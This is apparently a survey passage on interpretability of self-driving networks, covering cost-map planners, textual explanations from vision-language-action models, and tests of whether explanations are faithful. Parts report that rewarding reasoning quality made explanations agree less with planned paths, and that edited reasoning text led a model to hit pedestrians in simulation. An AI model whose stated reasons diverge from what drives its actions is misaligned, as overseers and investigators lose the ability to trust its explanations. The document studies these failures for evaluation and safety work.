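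Here $o_k(\tau,t,\lambda)$ is the highest probability of finding a road user of class $k$ in the area that the car would cover, plus a margin $\lambda$. The first term penalizes driving into occupied space, and the second penalizes passing close by at a high speed $v$. The weights $w$ are learned. The planner has other named costs, including one for running a red light, though it receives the state of the light as an input and doesn't detect it. In the braking scene, an investigator could read the light's cost and the car's cost separately, set either to zero and have the planner choose a path again.

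Using probabilities also makes the planner less likely to ignore an object that the network is unsure about. A detector that reports only objects above a probability of 0.5 drops a stopped car that it rates at 0.4, so the planner receives an empty lane. With occupancy probabilities and a weight of 10, the same car still adds a penalty of 4, which may be enough to make the planner brake.

Within five seconds, 1.78% of the planned paths led to a collision, compared with 5.22% for the planner of Zeng and colleagues. Sadat and colleagues suggest that the planner's consistent use of its predictions may explain the improvement. But they also mention that the predictions are smoother over time and that the planner checks the car's whole area, whereas the older one checked only its centre, so the improvement can't be attributed to the bottleneck alone. Joint training could also make the display misleading.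 For example, the network could learn to mark an empty junction as slightly occupied because human drivers slow down there. The planner would then be using the occupancy shown in the display, but that occupancy would be wrong. The loss on the occupancy predictions discourages this but doesn't rule it out.

Both planners depend on lasers and detailed maps. *Lift, Splat, Shoot* (2020) describes a similar cost map that is learned from cameras alone and used to score about 1,000 template paths.

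### What current planners kept

*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents UniAD, which combines most of these displays in one camera-based network. UniAD detects and tracks objects, draws a map, and predicts motion and occupancy before it plans. According to *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024), its modules pass information on as queries, which are learned lists of numbers. The planner receives these queries rather than the boxes and maps a person sees. The queries may contain more than the boxes show, so the planner isn't limited to the displayed information.

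Some later designs loosened the link further. *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes PARA-Drive as fully parallel, which makes its displays closer to side outputs. *Less is More* (2025) cites research suggesting that a planner needs only the features relevant to driving and need not reconstruct the whole scene. *MOJITO* (2026) notes, however, that GTRS and another recent planner, DiffusionDrive, still rely on features from a perception stage.

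Showing how a network scores paths has lasted better than showing its scene. GTRS and DrivoR both still predict named sub-scores. If a planner combines its sub-scores by a fixed formula, they form a bottleneck, because the choice of path depends on nothing else. But a sub-score's name doesn't guarantee that the network computed it from what the name suggests. For example, a car ahead influenced GTRS's traffic-light score.

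### What readable stages cost

Labels for a displayed scene are expensive. Zeng and colleagues' dataset has about 1.4 million frames, with 3D boxes around vehicles every tenth of a second. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists other weaknesses of systems with separate stages, including errors that build up from one stage to the next and information lost between stages.

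Planners can do well without hand-made 3D labels, the most expensive kind. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) reports a collision rate at three seconds of 0.43% for a planner trained without them, compared with 0.71% for UniAD. The planner also ran 3.4 times as fast as UniAD.

The most recent comparison on a common benchmark comes from Gagvani and colleagues, whose planner has no labelled map, objects or occupancy, only a side output for depth. On Waymo's open-loop benchmark of rare situations, its average error was 1.40 metres, against 1.48 for GTRS, 1.49 for DrivoR and 1.50 for Latent TransFuser. It also scored slightly higher on human raters' preferences, with 7.765 against 7.688 for GTRS and 7.645 for DrivoR. This is good evidence that a planner can compete without displaying its scene, though it doesn't show that scene labels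 are useless, because the four planners differ in many other ways.

Intermediate predictions look more useful in experiments that remove parts of a single planner. The planner in *Future-Aware End-to-End Driving* (2025) did worse when its planning stage no longer received features of a predicted future scene. *DriveMamba* (2026) reports that training on the intermediate tasks helps a planner converge and benefit from a larger network. *MAP* (2025) describes a planner that dropped tracking, motion prediction and occupancy to save memory. It followed the human path closely and rarely left the road, but its collision rate was relatively high, which the paper hypothesises is due to the missing modules.

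The most useful experiment would train one planner three times on the same data, with a bottleneck, with a side output and with neither, and then let all three versions drive. None of these results comes from such an experiment. Until someone runs it, the best guess is that removing the scene display would have little effect on driving quality on ordinary roads but might reduce protection against collisions. Investigators would also lose a quick way to find out whether the network had detected the stopped car.

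## Having the network state its reasons in words

A sentence such as "stopping for the red light" is easier to read than a cost volume or a list of sub-scores, and it names a cause. But a network can produce such a sentence even when the sentence has no connection to its driving. A language model given an image containing a red light and told that the car is braking can guess a reason that nearly everyone would accept.

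Developers connect the words to the driving in three main ways. In the table, $o$ stands for the camera images and other inputs, $h$ for internal features, $\tau$ for the path or driving command, and $w$ for the words.

| Arrangement | Order of computation | What has to hold for the words to be faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Captioner | $\tau = \pi(o)$, then $w = c(o, h, \tau)$ | A second network has to identify what the finished driving network responded to |
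| Joint prediction | $h = f(o)$, then $\tau = g(h)$ and $w = r(h)$ | The features that produce the reason also have to produce the action |
| Reasoning first | $w$ from $o$, then $\tau$ from $o$ and $w$ | The words have to depend on the object they name, and the path on what the words mean |

Editing the sentence can't change the path if a captioner wrote it or the model predicted both jointly. If the model states its reasons before planning, editing them can change the path, but the path also depends directly on the images, so the model may plan without using its stated reasons.

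### Captions for a finished controller

Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, built what they believe was the first captioner for a driving network. Their controller receives four camera frames and the car's motion, and predicts acceleration and change of course using an attention map. They trained the controller, froze it, then trained a second network, the captioner, to write sentences such as "the car slows down because the light is red". The captioner also receives the controller's two outputs.

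The example sentences come from BDD-X, a dataset Kim and colleagues made from 6,984 dashboard-camera videos, about 77 hours of footage. Paid annotators imagined they were driving instructors and wrote down what the driver was doing and why. Their reasons are therefore an observer's explanations of a human driver's behaviour, not the driver's own account or a description of what a network computed. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that nobody can currently collect true explanations of a controller for training. *X-Blocks* (2026) describes BDD-X as a benchmark that many later studies use, and the same limitation applies to those studies.

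To tie the words to the controller, the team tried two kinds of alignment. In the strong version, the captioner uses the image features as weighted by the controller's attention. In the weak version, it has its own attention map $\alpha^j$, and training penalises differences from the controller's map $\alpha^c$:

$$\mathcal{L}_a = \lambda_a \sum_t \sum_i \alpha^c_{t,i} \log \frac{\alpha^c_{t,i}}{\alpha^j_{t,i}}$$

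A third version has its own map and no penalty. Judges rated the explanations for 250 video segments, and an explanation counted as correct if at least two of three judges accepted it. The weakly aligned version was correct on 66.0% of segments, the unaligned one on 64.0% and the strongly aligned one on 62.4%. The top two differ by only five segments, which could easily be chance.

These ratings measure plausibility. The strongly aligned version uses the same visual evidence as the controller, yet it scored lowest. Kim and colleagues suggest that the controller may also attend to places where a stop sign could be, which might confuse the captioner. Alignment also has the limits of any attention map. If a highlighted region contains both the light and the car beneath it, the captioner can name either.

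One of their checks on the annotators used 165 clips where two annotators had described the action identically. The annotators' reasons scored 200.7 on CIDEr, a measure of shared phrases, while a reason borrowed from a different video with the same action scored 136.7, about two thirds as much. Knowing that the car is slowing down is therefore enough to guess much of the usual reason, and the captioner gets this information from the controller's outputs.

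### Predicting the action and the reason together

*Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2020) replaced free text with a fixed list of 21 reasons. Its dataset, BDD-OIA, has 22,924 five-second clips of busy streets. Annotators marked which of four actions were possible in each clip and which reasons applied. These labels are even further from a driving network, because they cover what the scene allowed and not only what the driver did.

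The network receives the last frame of a clip, detects objects, selects the ten that seem most relevant and predicts both actions and reasons. Training minimises $\mathcal{L}_A + \lambda \mathcal{L}_E$, the error in the actions plus the error in the reasons weighted by $\lambda$. The F1 score for actions, which penalises both missed and false predictions, rose from 0.675 without reasons ($\lambda = 0$) to 0.734 with equal weight ($\lambda = 1$). The score for left turns and lane changes rose most, from 0.419 to 0.630, while the score for stopping rose only from 0.758 to 0.781.

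This is decent evidence that reasons are useful as extra labels, particularly for actions with few examples, but much weaker evidence that the network acts for the reasons it gives. The reasons are a side output, so removing them after training would not change the predicted actions.

The reasons were also much less accurate than the actions, with an F1 score of 0.422. According to the dataset's published counts, 10,432 clips have the action "stop/slow down". "Traffic light" appears as the reason 5,381 times, but a car as an obstacle only 233 times. A network that gave the traffic light as the reason for every stop would match the labels about half the time. Some labels also don't match the image. *VLMs Guided Interpretable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving* (2025) shows an image labelled "traffic light is green" in which no traffic light is visible. The light may have been visible earlier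 in the clip, but a network that receives only the last frame would learn from such labels to give reasons without evidence.

### Models that write their reasoning first

A vision-language-action model is a language model that takes in camera images and produces a driving path as well as text. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes NVIDIA's version, which works in three steps:

1. It turns the camera images, the car's recent motion and any route instruction into tokens.
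2. A language model writes a short piece of reasoning that names a driving decision and its causes.
3. A smaller network, the action expert, starts from random noise and refines it into accelerations and curvatures for the next six seconds or so.

The action expert receives the language model's stored activations for the images, the motion and the reasoning. The reasoning can influence the path, but the design doesn't require it to. Writing 40 tokens of reasoning takes 70 of the 99 milliseconds the model needs for each plan, so developers have a reason to skip it. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that some models compute the text and the path from shared visual features, without making the path explicitly depend on the text. These models do joint prediction, even if their developers call the text reasoning.

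NVIDIA's team trained Alpamayo-R1 on 700,000 video segments with written reasoning. BDD-X annotators could move back and forth through a video, so their reasons might refer to events after the decision. NVIDIA's labellers first marked possible causes in the two seconds before the decision, then watched the next six seconds to identify the decision. People checked about a tenth of the data, and other AI models labelled the rest. Labelling in this order reduces hindsight, but the labels still explain the recorded driving rather than the network's computation.

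Under one labelling rule, labellers should prefer the immediate cause, such as a stopped car ahead, over a background condition, such as a red light when the driver isn't first in the queue. In the braking scene, a model that learned this rule would write "stopping for the car ahead" even if its path responded only to the light. A captioner that learned from BDD-X might name the light, and the difference could come entirely from the annotators' instructions.

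Models trained with reasoning seem to plan somewhat better. On difficult recorded scenes, the closest of six sampled paths was on average 0.868 metres from the recorded one, compared with 0.994 metres for a model trained on the same scenes without reasoning. In 75 simulated scenarios, the car left the road in 11% of runs with reasoning and 17% without. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, a change well within the uncertainty, and the distance driven between at-fault events hardly changed.

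The models in these comparisons were trained separately, so the improvement may come from training on reasons, as it did for Xu and colleagues, rather than from using the words while driving. In *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), however, removing the reasoning from the training data made little difference to planning scores, while removing the car's motion and navigation information lowered them a lot.

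*SimLingo* (2025) describes a camera-only model that also learns to turn language instructions into matching actions, a task called Action Dreaming. This training should strengthen the link between language and the path the model plans. But a model that follows a person's instruction doesn't necessarily plan from a reason it wrote itself.

### Checking whether the words and the path agree

The simplest test compares the manoeuvre in the text with the path. After training on labelled examples, Alpamayo-R1 went through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own outputs and training favours those with higher rewards. Another AI model graded how well the reasoning matched the reference reasoning, and a rule-based program gave a reward of 1 if the stated manoeuvre matched the path and 0 otherwise. The results for a small version of the model were:

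| Training | Reasoning grade (0 to 5) | Agreement of words and path | Average path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| With a reward for reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| With rewards for reasoning and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| With a safety reward as well | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the reasoning made the text look much better but agree less often with the path. This is good evidence that graders can't judge faithfulness from the text alone. The agreement reward fixed the mismatch, but it checks only the manoeuvre. "Stopping for the red light" and "stopping for the car ahead" both describe a stop, so both receive the full reward.

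*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes checking, while the car is driving, whether the model's words match its planned action. This could catch a model that writes "stop" while planning to drive on, but it would miss a false reason given for a real stop.

A model's words can also agree with its path without influencing it. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and its successor Alpamayo-1.5 in CARLA. When a stopped car was blocking the lane 10 to 20 metres ahead, ORION's words matched its commanded speed change 92% of the time, and Alpamayo-1.5's only 13%. The low figure is partly because the Alpamayo models tend to brake early and then keep writing "slow down" when the car is already crawling. When the researchers changed the words, Alpamayo-1.5's path responded to their meaning, but ORION's did not.

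### Changing the words and measuring the path

Nguyen and colleagues replaced each model's reasoning with other text and kept its other inputs fixed. As a control, they passed the model's own text through the same procedure, and the path didn't change at all.

On an empty road, adding a false statement that there was a car ahead to Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning shortened its planned movement over two seconds by an average of 0.39 metres. A false pedestrian shortened it by 0.35 metres, and an instruction to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 metres. The braking effects accumulated when the model drove. After 5.9 seconds with the false car in its reasoning, it had travelled 20.1 metres less than normal. On another empty road, the model invented obstacles such as speed bumps and animals and got stuck in all four trials, but it finished all four when given text telling it to accelerate.

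ORION's path also responded to its text, but not to the meaning. The team took text that the model had written while braking and inserted it throughout another run:

| Text given to ORION | Steps with a shorter path | Average change over three seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Its own braking text | 81.9% | −0.437 m |
| The same words in random order | 81.4% | −0.429 m |
| The word "depicts", repeated | 90.4% | −0.846 m |

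*ORION* (2025), which introduced the model, claims "surprising interpretability" based on example scenes and describes the path as following the reasoning. The test with nonsense text is strong evidence against that claim. A test that only deleted the reasoning could have missed this, because a change in the path would have looked like evidence that the reasoning mattered.

Other experiments found less influence in Alpamayo-1.5. Manalu and colleagues, who also removed named objects from camera images, edited the reasoning of four models. They reversed the decision, inserted a decision from another scene, replaced the text with filler or deleted it. Since any new wording might move the path slightly, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase:

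$$\Delta_T = D(a_T, a_{\text{self}}) - D(a_{\text{paraphrase}}, a_{\text{self}})$$

Here $D$ is the distance between two paths, $a_{\text{self}}$ is the path planned from the model's own text, and $a_T$ and $a_{\text{paraphrase}}$ are the paths planned from the edited text and the paraphrase. If a reversed decision moved the path by 0.5 metres and a paraphrase moved it by 0.4, only 0.1 metres would count as an effect of meaning. Across the models and two benchmarks, changing the meaning of the text moved the paths much less than blanking the cameras did.

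*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports an even weaker link between the reasoning and the path. The researchers gave Alpamayo-1.5 contradictory reasoning for the same scene, calling for emergency braking, a turn or strong acceleration. The model produced nearly identical paths, and the researchers found no measurable influence of the text, even with the images removed. They conclude that the model produces its reasoning in parallel with the path. This overstates the separation in the design, because Alpamayo's action expert receives the reasoning, but it may describe how the model behaved in their test.

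The conflict most likely arises because text matters more when the images are unfamiliar or unclear. The Alpamayo models learned from real roads, so they probably interpret CARLA's simulated images less accurately, and Nguyen and colleagues treat the sizes of their effects as upper bounds. They also tested Alpamayo-1.5 with obstacles on the simulated road and inserted text that falsely described the road as clear. The car hit a pedestrian near the curb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. The text had no effect when the obstacle was a stopped car in the lane. Without the false text, the model always stopped.

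But a small change in one plan can matter. The 0.39 metres that Nguyen and colleagues measured would look minor in an open-loop test, but it grew to a gap of 20 metres when repeated over many plans. Manalu and colleagues' measure could therefore understate how much the words would affect a moving car.

The released version of Alpamayo-R1 showed effects three to five times weaker than those in Alpamayo-1.5. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to the released version's lack of reinforcement learning. But they also say Alpamayo-1.5 has a stronger language model and more training data, so the cause is uncertain.

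Few experiments have changed the reasoning text of a trained driving model, and only Nguyen and colleagues seem to have let the models drive on the altered text. There is even less evidence on whether the stated reasons stay the same without images. Manalu and colleagues blanked the cameras, but measured the path rather than the reasons. Even with working cameras, the reasons can mention things that aren't there. In Nguyen and colleagues' pedestrian scenes, ORION's text did this 60% to 72% of the time, compared with 3% to 21% for the Alpamayo models.

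*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes rewards meant to strengthen the link during training. One of them compares how probable the model considers its own path $\hat{a}$ with and without its reasoning $z$:

$$r = \tanh\big(\alpha\,[\log p(\hat{a} \mid o, z) - \log p(\hat{a} \mid o)]\big)$$

The reward is positive if the reasoning makes the path more probable. This is a better test than checking agreement, because it depends on what the text adds to the images. However, a model could earn the reward by writing "slowing down" followed by any reason, since the stated manoeuvre alone makes a slower path more probable.

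### When "stopping for the red light" is a guess

Suppose the network in the braking scene responds only to the stopped car, but the sentence reads "stopping for the red light". In all three arrangements, erasing the car from the images while leaving the light red exposes the mistake, because the network then drives through the light. If a network instead still stops with the car erased, the red light is enough to make it stop. The sentence is then not false, though it may be incomplete, since the car alone might also be enough.

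Turning the light green is less informative, because the stopped car alone may keep the network braking. If a captioner then switches to "stopping for the car ahead", this shows only that its caption changes with the scene.

Each arrangement also allows a more specific test:

| Arrangement | Test | Sign of a guess |
|---|---|---|
| Captioner | Keep the images and replace the braking value it receives with acceleration | The sentence becomes "speeding up because the light is green" or gives another reason to fit the new action |
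| Joint prediction | Suppress the internal features that raise the score for "red light" in a scene without the car | The reason disappears but the prediction to stop stays the same |
| Reasoning first | Replace the sentence with "the light is green, driving on" and keep the images | The path barely changes |

The last test needs paraphrase and shuffled-word controls, because ORION's path would have changed for the wrong reasons. A model can also fail the test and still stop for the red light, if its path responds to the light directly through the images. The sentence then names the right cause, but the model didn't use the sentence to plan.

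Editing the sentence can't easily show whether the network stopped for the light or the car. Both are reasons to stop, so replacing "stopping for the red light" with "stopping for the car ahead" should barely change the path, even in a model that plans entirely from its words. The two reasons lead to different behaviour only when the car ahead drives off while the light is still red, which a closed-loop simulation can include. If the network then follows the car through the junction, it wasn't waiting for the light.

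## Testing whether an explanation is faithful to the network

A saliency map that marks the red light looks equally convincing whether the network braked for the light or for a stopped car. Five tests can catch some of the false maps. It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least work, because a clear failure early on can make the later ones unnecessary.

| Step | What the tester does | What failing means | What passing means |
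|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Randomisation | Replaces trained weights with random ones and recomputes the map | The map stays the same, so it can't show what the network learned | The map depends on the weights in some way |
| 2. Deletion and insertion | Removes or restores pixels in the map's order and reruns the network | The marked pixels matter no more than others | The marked pixels matter more, unless the damage to the image caused the difference |
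| 3. Retraining | Removes the marked pixels from all images and trains a new network | The new network does just as well, so the pixels were useless or the rest of the image duplicates them | The pixels were useful for the task, though perhaps not to the original network |
| 4. Planted cue | Trains a network to rely on a known false cue and computes its maps | The method misses a cue that certainly influences the output | The method can find cues of that kind |
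| 5. Stability | Compares maps across tiny changes, video frames and methods | The map changes while the scene and the output don't, so a single map is unreliable | The map is repeatable, though it may be wrong every time |

### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two randomisation tests and tried them on image classifiers. In the first, they replaced the learned weights with random ones in stages, from the output layer back to the first layer. After each stage they recomputed the saliency map and measured how similar it was to the original. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

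Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, which drops negative values as the gradient passes back through the network, failed. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. The maps from both failing methods barely changed even when every weight was random. An edge filter, which doesn't use a network, produced very similar pictures.

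With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible in the map after several blocks of layers were randomized, because the method multiplies the gradient by the pixel values and the image shows through. But the signs of the values lost all relation to those in the original map almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. In a driving network, the sign shows whether a pixel pushes the output toward left or right, or toward braking or accelerating. A map that shows only the strength of the influence therefore leaves out the sign, the part that depends most on the network.

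For VisualBackProp, part of the result follows from the formula. In PilotNet, the first layers to be randomised would be the fully connected ones, which the method never uses. The steering would become nonsense, but the map would stay exactly the same until the randomisation reached the convolutional layers.

The second test needs care with video. Frames a tenth of a second apart look nearly identical, so after shuffling, the network would have to steer very differently for almost the same image. It might instead learn to always output the average steering value, which would leave a map nothing to explain. Using frames that are far apart would avoid this. Both tests also work outside classification. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies them to networks that locate objects.

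Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accept that a map should depend on the weights, but object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. They give two reasons:

- Pure noise gets a nearly perfect score, because two noise maps don't resemble each other. Gradient maps are noisy, which may be part of why they did so well.
- Randomising the upper layers leaves some of the network's behaviour in place. If the lower layers don't respond to a lake in the photograph, no upper layers can respond to it either, so a faithful map leaves the lake dark both times.

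They also found that the randomisation test conflicts with other tests. Guided Backpropagation did worse than gradients under randomisation but clearly better when the team covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the output. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Guided Backpropagation passed modified randomisation tests that used a different task.

These objections seem right, but the test is still useful as a minimum standard. If the output has become meaningless and the map hasn't changed at all, the map can't explain the output. Beyond that, how much the map changes is a poor measure of its quality. The result also depends on the task, so a developer should run the test on the driving network itself rather than rely on results from photographs of birds.

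### Removing pixels in the order of the map

Petsiuk and colleagues, who developed RISE, also proposed the deletion and insertion tests. As *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes them, deletion removes the most important pixels first and records how the predicted class's score falls, while insertion starts from an empty image and adds the most important pixels first. The area under each curve summarises the result, and a good map has a small area for deletion and a large one for insertion.

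A steering value has no class score that ought to fall, so it is easier to plot how far the output moves. Let $o_{-k}$ be the image without the top $k$ percent of pixels, and $o_{+k}$ the image with only those pixels:

$$D(k) = \big|F(o) - F(o_{-k})\big|, \qquad I(k) = \big|F(o) - F(o_{+k})\big|$$

With a good map, $D$ rises quickly and $I$ falls quickly. For a planned path, the distance between the two paths replaces the absolute difference.

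Here is a hypothetical deletion test of a steering network:

| Pixels removed | Change in steering, map order | Change in steering, random order |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4° | 1° |
| 20% | 6° | 2° |
| 30% | 7° | 4° |
| Mean | 5.7° | 2.3° |

The marked pixels have more than twice the effect of randomly chosen ones. The result from one random order could be due to chance, so a tester should try perhaps a hundred and count how many change the steering as much as the map's order does. Scattered single pixels are also a weak comparison, because removing them leaves small gaps that a network can fill in, while following the map usually removes whole patches. Suppose random patches of the same size and shape changed the steering by 3, 5 and 6 degrees, a mean of 4.7. Most of the map's advantage would then come from removing patches, wherever they are. The order produced by an edge filter is another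 good comparison.

Reporting $D(100)$, the change when every pixel is removed, also helps. If the planner's path hardly changes because the planner mostly continues the car's present motion, even the best possible map explains very little.

Deletion and insertion can contradict each other. Consider a map that marks only the red light, and two networks that both brake fully in the braking scene:

| Network | Light removed | Only the light kept | Verdict on the map |
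|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes for either the light or the car | Still brakes | Still brakes | Fails deletion, passes insertion |
| Brakes only if both are present | Stops braking | Doesn't brake | Passes deletion, fails insertion |

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three common measures, including versions of deletion and insertion, can disagree about which of two explanations is more faithful. They argue that the choice of measure must depend on the explanation's purpose. That seems right for driving too. An investigator who wants to know what would have prevented a stop needs deletion, while a certifier who wants to know whether a red light is enough to stop the car needs insertion.

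Scores from different scenes are hard to compare because a 4-degree change in steering angle is large on a gentle bend but small in a sharp turn. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) reports a similar problem for a pedestrian detector, where deletion scores depended on how strongly the network detected the person. Even when detection strength was equal, the same detector and explanation method scored differently on two driving datasets, PIE and JAAD. A good score on one company's test roads is therefore weak evidence that explanation maps from another city are faithful.

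### Retraining without the marked pixels

Images with missing pixels look unlike anything in the training data, so a network may fail on them for that reason alone. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, a trained classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new classifier trained on such damaged photographs reached 63.5%, so most of the useful information was still there.

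Their test, called ROAR (remove and retrain), builds on this:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the damaged images, five times for each level.
4. Compare its accuracy with that of networks trained on images with randomly removed pixels.

If the inputs that a map ranks highest are removed and a new network is trained on what remains, lower accuracy indicates a better map. A test of this idea used artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and a ranking that put the useless features first. When features were removed in that order without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until the 12 useless features were gone.

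On three large sets of photographs, gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than random removal. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which average over many noisy copies of the image, did much better. Ordinary SmoothGrad also averages over noisy copies, but it did worse than a single map.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) shows why a drop in accuracy doesn't support Hooker and colleagues' conclusion that the original network very likely used the removed pixels. Blurring a finished map can't add information about the network, because the blur uses only the map. Yet blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 on ROAD, a later variant. This is probably because the pixels removed using a blurred map form connected patches. On bird photographs, accuracy was 71.0% after removing half of the pixels at random,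 but 28.2% after removing one random rectangle of the same area.

They also prove this with a two-pixel example in which the correct label depends only on the first pixel. A map that always marks the first pixel gets the best possible score, even for a network that uses the second. ROAR therefore measures how useful the marked pixels are for the task, not which pixels a particular network relied on.

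In the braking scene, suppose the original network brakes only for red lights, and a faithful map marks them. If every light is erased from the training images, a new network trained on them can learn to brake for the stopped cars instead. Its error barely rises, so the faithful map fails the test. The new network could also learn to brake for a grey patch in the shape of a traffic light.

ROAR is even less useful for comparing maps when planning is tested open-loop. On nuScenes, a small network without any images came as close to the human driver's path as the camera-based planners did. Removing every pixel and retraining would therefore hardly raise the error, whichever pixels the map had marked. The retrained networks would have to drive in closed-loop tests to show a difference.

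Computing time is another obstacle. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods and control orders at five levels on three datasets, with five runs each, for a total of 1,350 trained networks. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) needed 120 training runs for eight methods. That was too many for the large ImageNet dataset, so the paper used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images. A modest driving test with four methods, a random order and an edge filter, at five levels with three runs each, would take 90 training runs. It would also require maps for the training images. At 174 seconds per sample, the fastest time that Yang and colleagues report for their method, 100,000 samples would take about 200 days on one such machine. ROAR is realistic for a network the size of PilotNet with a fast saliency method. For a current planner, it's probably not worth the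 money.

### Planting a false cue

A tester can avoid some of this uncertainty by deciding in advance what the network will rely on. For a driving network, the procedure could look like this:

1. Record an expert program in a simulator. Add a small grey square to one corner of the image in 95% of the frames where the expert brakes, and in 5% of the others.
2. Clone the expert from these images.
3. Check that the network uses the square. It should brake when the square appears on an empty road, and brake less when the square disappears from a braking scene.
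4. Train a second network on images where the squares appear at random, unrelated to braking.
5. Compute maps for both networks on the same images.

If the square fills 1% of the image and receives 40% of the heat for the first network but only 2% for the second, the method has revealed the false cue. If it receives 40% for both, the method marks squares because they are conspicuous. Without the third step, we can't tell whether the network learned the cue, so a map that ignores the square might be correct.

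Nobody seems to have published such a test of saliency maps on a driving network. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* describes the closest one, which used simpler images. Each image contained two objects, and researchers trained one network to label the first object and another to label the second. The maps shown in the paper highlight the object that determines the label. In a similar test, researchers checked whether GIFT, the method that collects causes from many edited images, could find a flaw planted in a driving-scene classifier, but GIFT doesn't produce heat maps. De Haan and colleagues also gave their Atari networks a planted cue by printing the previous action on the screen, but they didn't use it to test explanations.

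A grey square is easy to find, and a method that finds it may still miss a cue that overlaps with a real object, such as a sticker on the bumper of the stopped car. A faint tint over the whole picture would be even harder to find, because a heat map has no single place to mark. A tester should therefore plant several kinds of cue and report each result separately. Failing on the square is much more informative than passing, because a method that misses an obvious cue can't be trusted to find a subtle one.

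### Stability and disagreement

Adebayo and colleagues cite two research teams, those of Ghorbani and Kindermans, who showed that someone can manipulate saliency maps. In the usual form of such an attack, a change too small for a person to notice leaves the network's output the same but moves the heat elsewhere. A simple function shows how this can happen to gradients:

$$F(x) = x + 0.01\,\sin(1000x), \qquad F'(x) = 1 + 10\cos(1000x)$$

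The second term never changes the output by more than 0.01. But the gradient swings between −9 and 11 as $x$ moves by about 0.003, so two nearly identical inputs can have opposite explanations. Both gradients are correct, so this fragility comes partly from the network and not only from the method. Either way, it is a practical problem for an accident investigator, because a manufacturer could present a slightly altered image with a more convenient map.

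Video allows a milder version of the test without an attacker. The scene and the steering usually barely change between neighbouring frames, so the map should barely change either, after correcting for the car's movement. A jump can still be legitimate if the network switched cues. In NVIDIA's tests, for example, when a lane marking disappeared, the heat moved to the marking on the other side. A tester can check whether the network switched cues by masking each marking in both frames.

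Methods that use random masks, such as RISE, also flicker because they draw new masks each time. Repeating the calculation on a single frame shows how much of the flicker comes from the method. Averaging maps over several frames reduces the flicker but doesn't make the maps more faithful, since even an edge filter, which doesn't use the network at all, produces very steady maps.

Agreement between methods may not confirm an explanation, because some methods are closely related. Adebayo and colleagues note that in certain networks, one form of layer-wise relevance propagation and one form of DeepLift, which compares activations with those for a baseline image, are both identical to multiplying the gradient by the input. Three matching maps may therefore provide little more evidence than one. When methods disagree, with one marking the light and another the car, averaging their maps would be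 a mistake. The four versions of the braking scene can show which map was wrong.

### Results from driving networks

Most published evaluations of maps from driving networks test whether the maps are useful for something else, usually for predicting mistakes. Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, had trained a model to predict from the driving scene when a driving network would deviate from the human driver. Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019), in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tried the same with saliency maps. They trained a PilotNet on 54,000 images, computed VisualBackProp maps from a deliberately undertrained copy, which makes more mistakes to learn from, and trained a second network to predict the steering error from the map. They counted an error of more than five degrees as unsafe. The predictor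 caught these shares of the unsafe frames:

| Steering wheel angle | Predictor given saliency maps | Predictor given camera images |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30° | 42% | 18% |
| 30–60° | 56% | 51% |
| 60–90° | 68% | 68% |

Mohseni and colleagues conclude that saliency maps predict failure better than raw images do. The table supports this only for small steering angles. Even there the evidence is incomplete, because they don't report a false-alarm rate, and a predictor that flagged every frame would catch every failure.

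The result also provides little evidence about faithfulness, because VisualBackProp doesn't use the steering output. Its maps can still be a useful warning of trouble when they show that the convolutional layers found no clear lane, even if they don't faithfully explain the steering.

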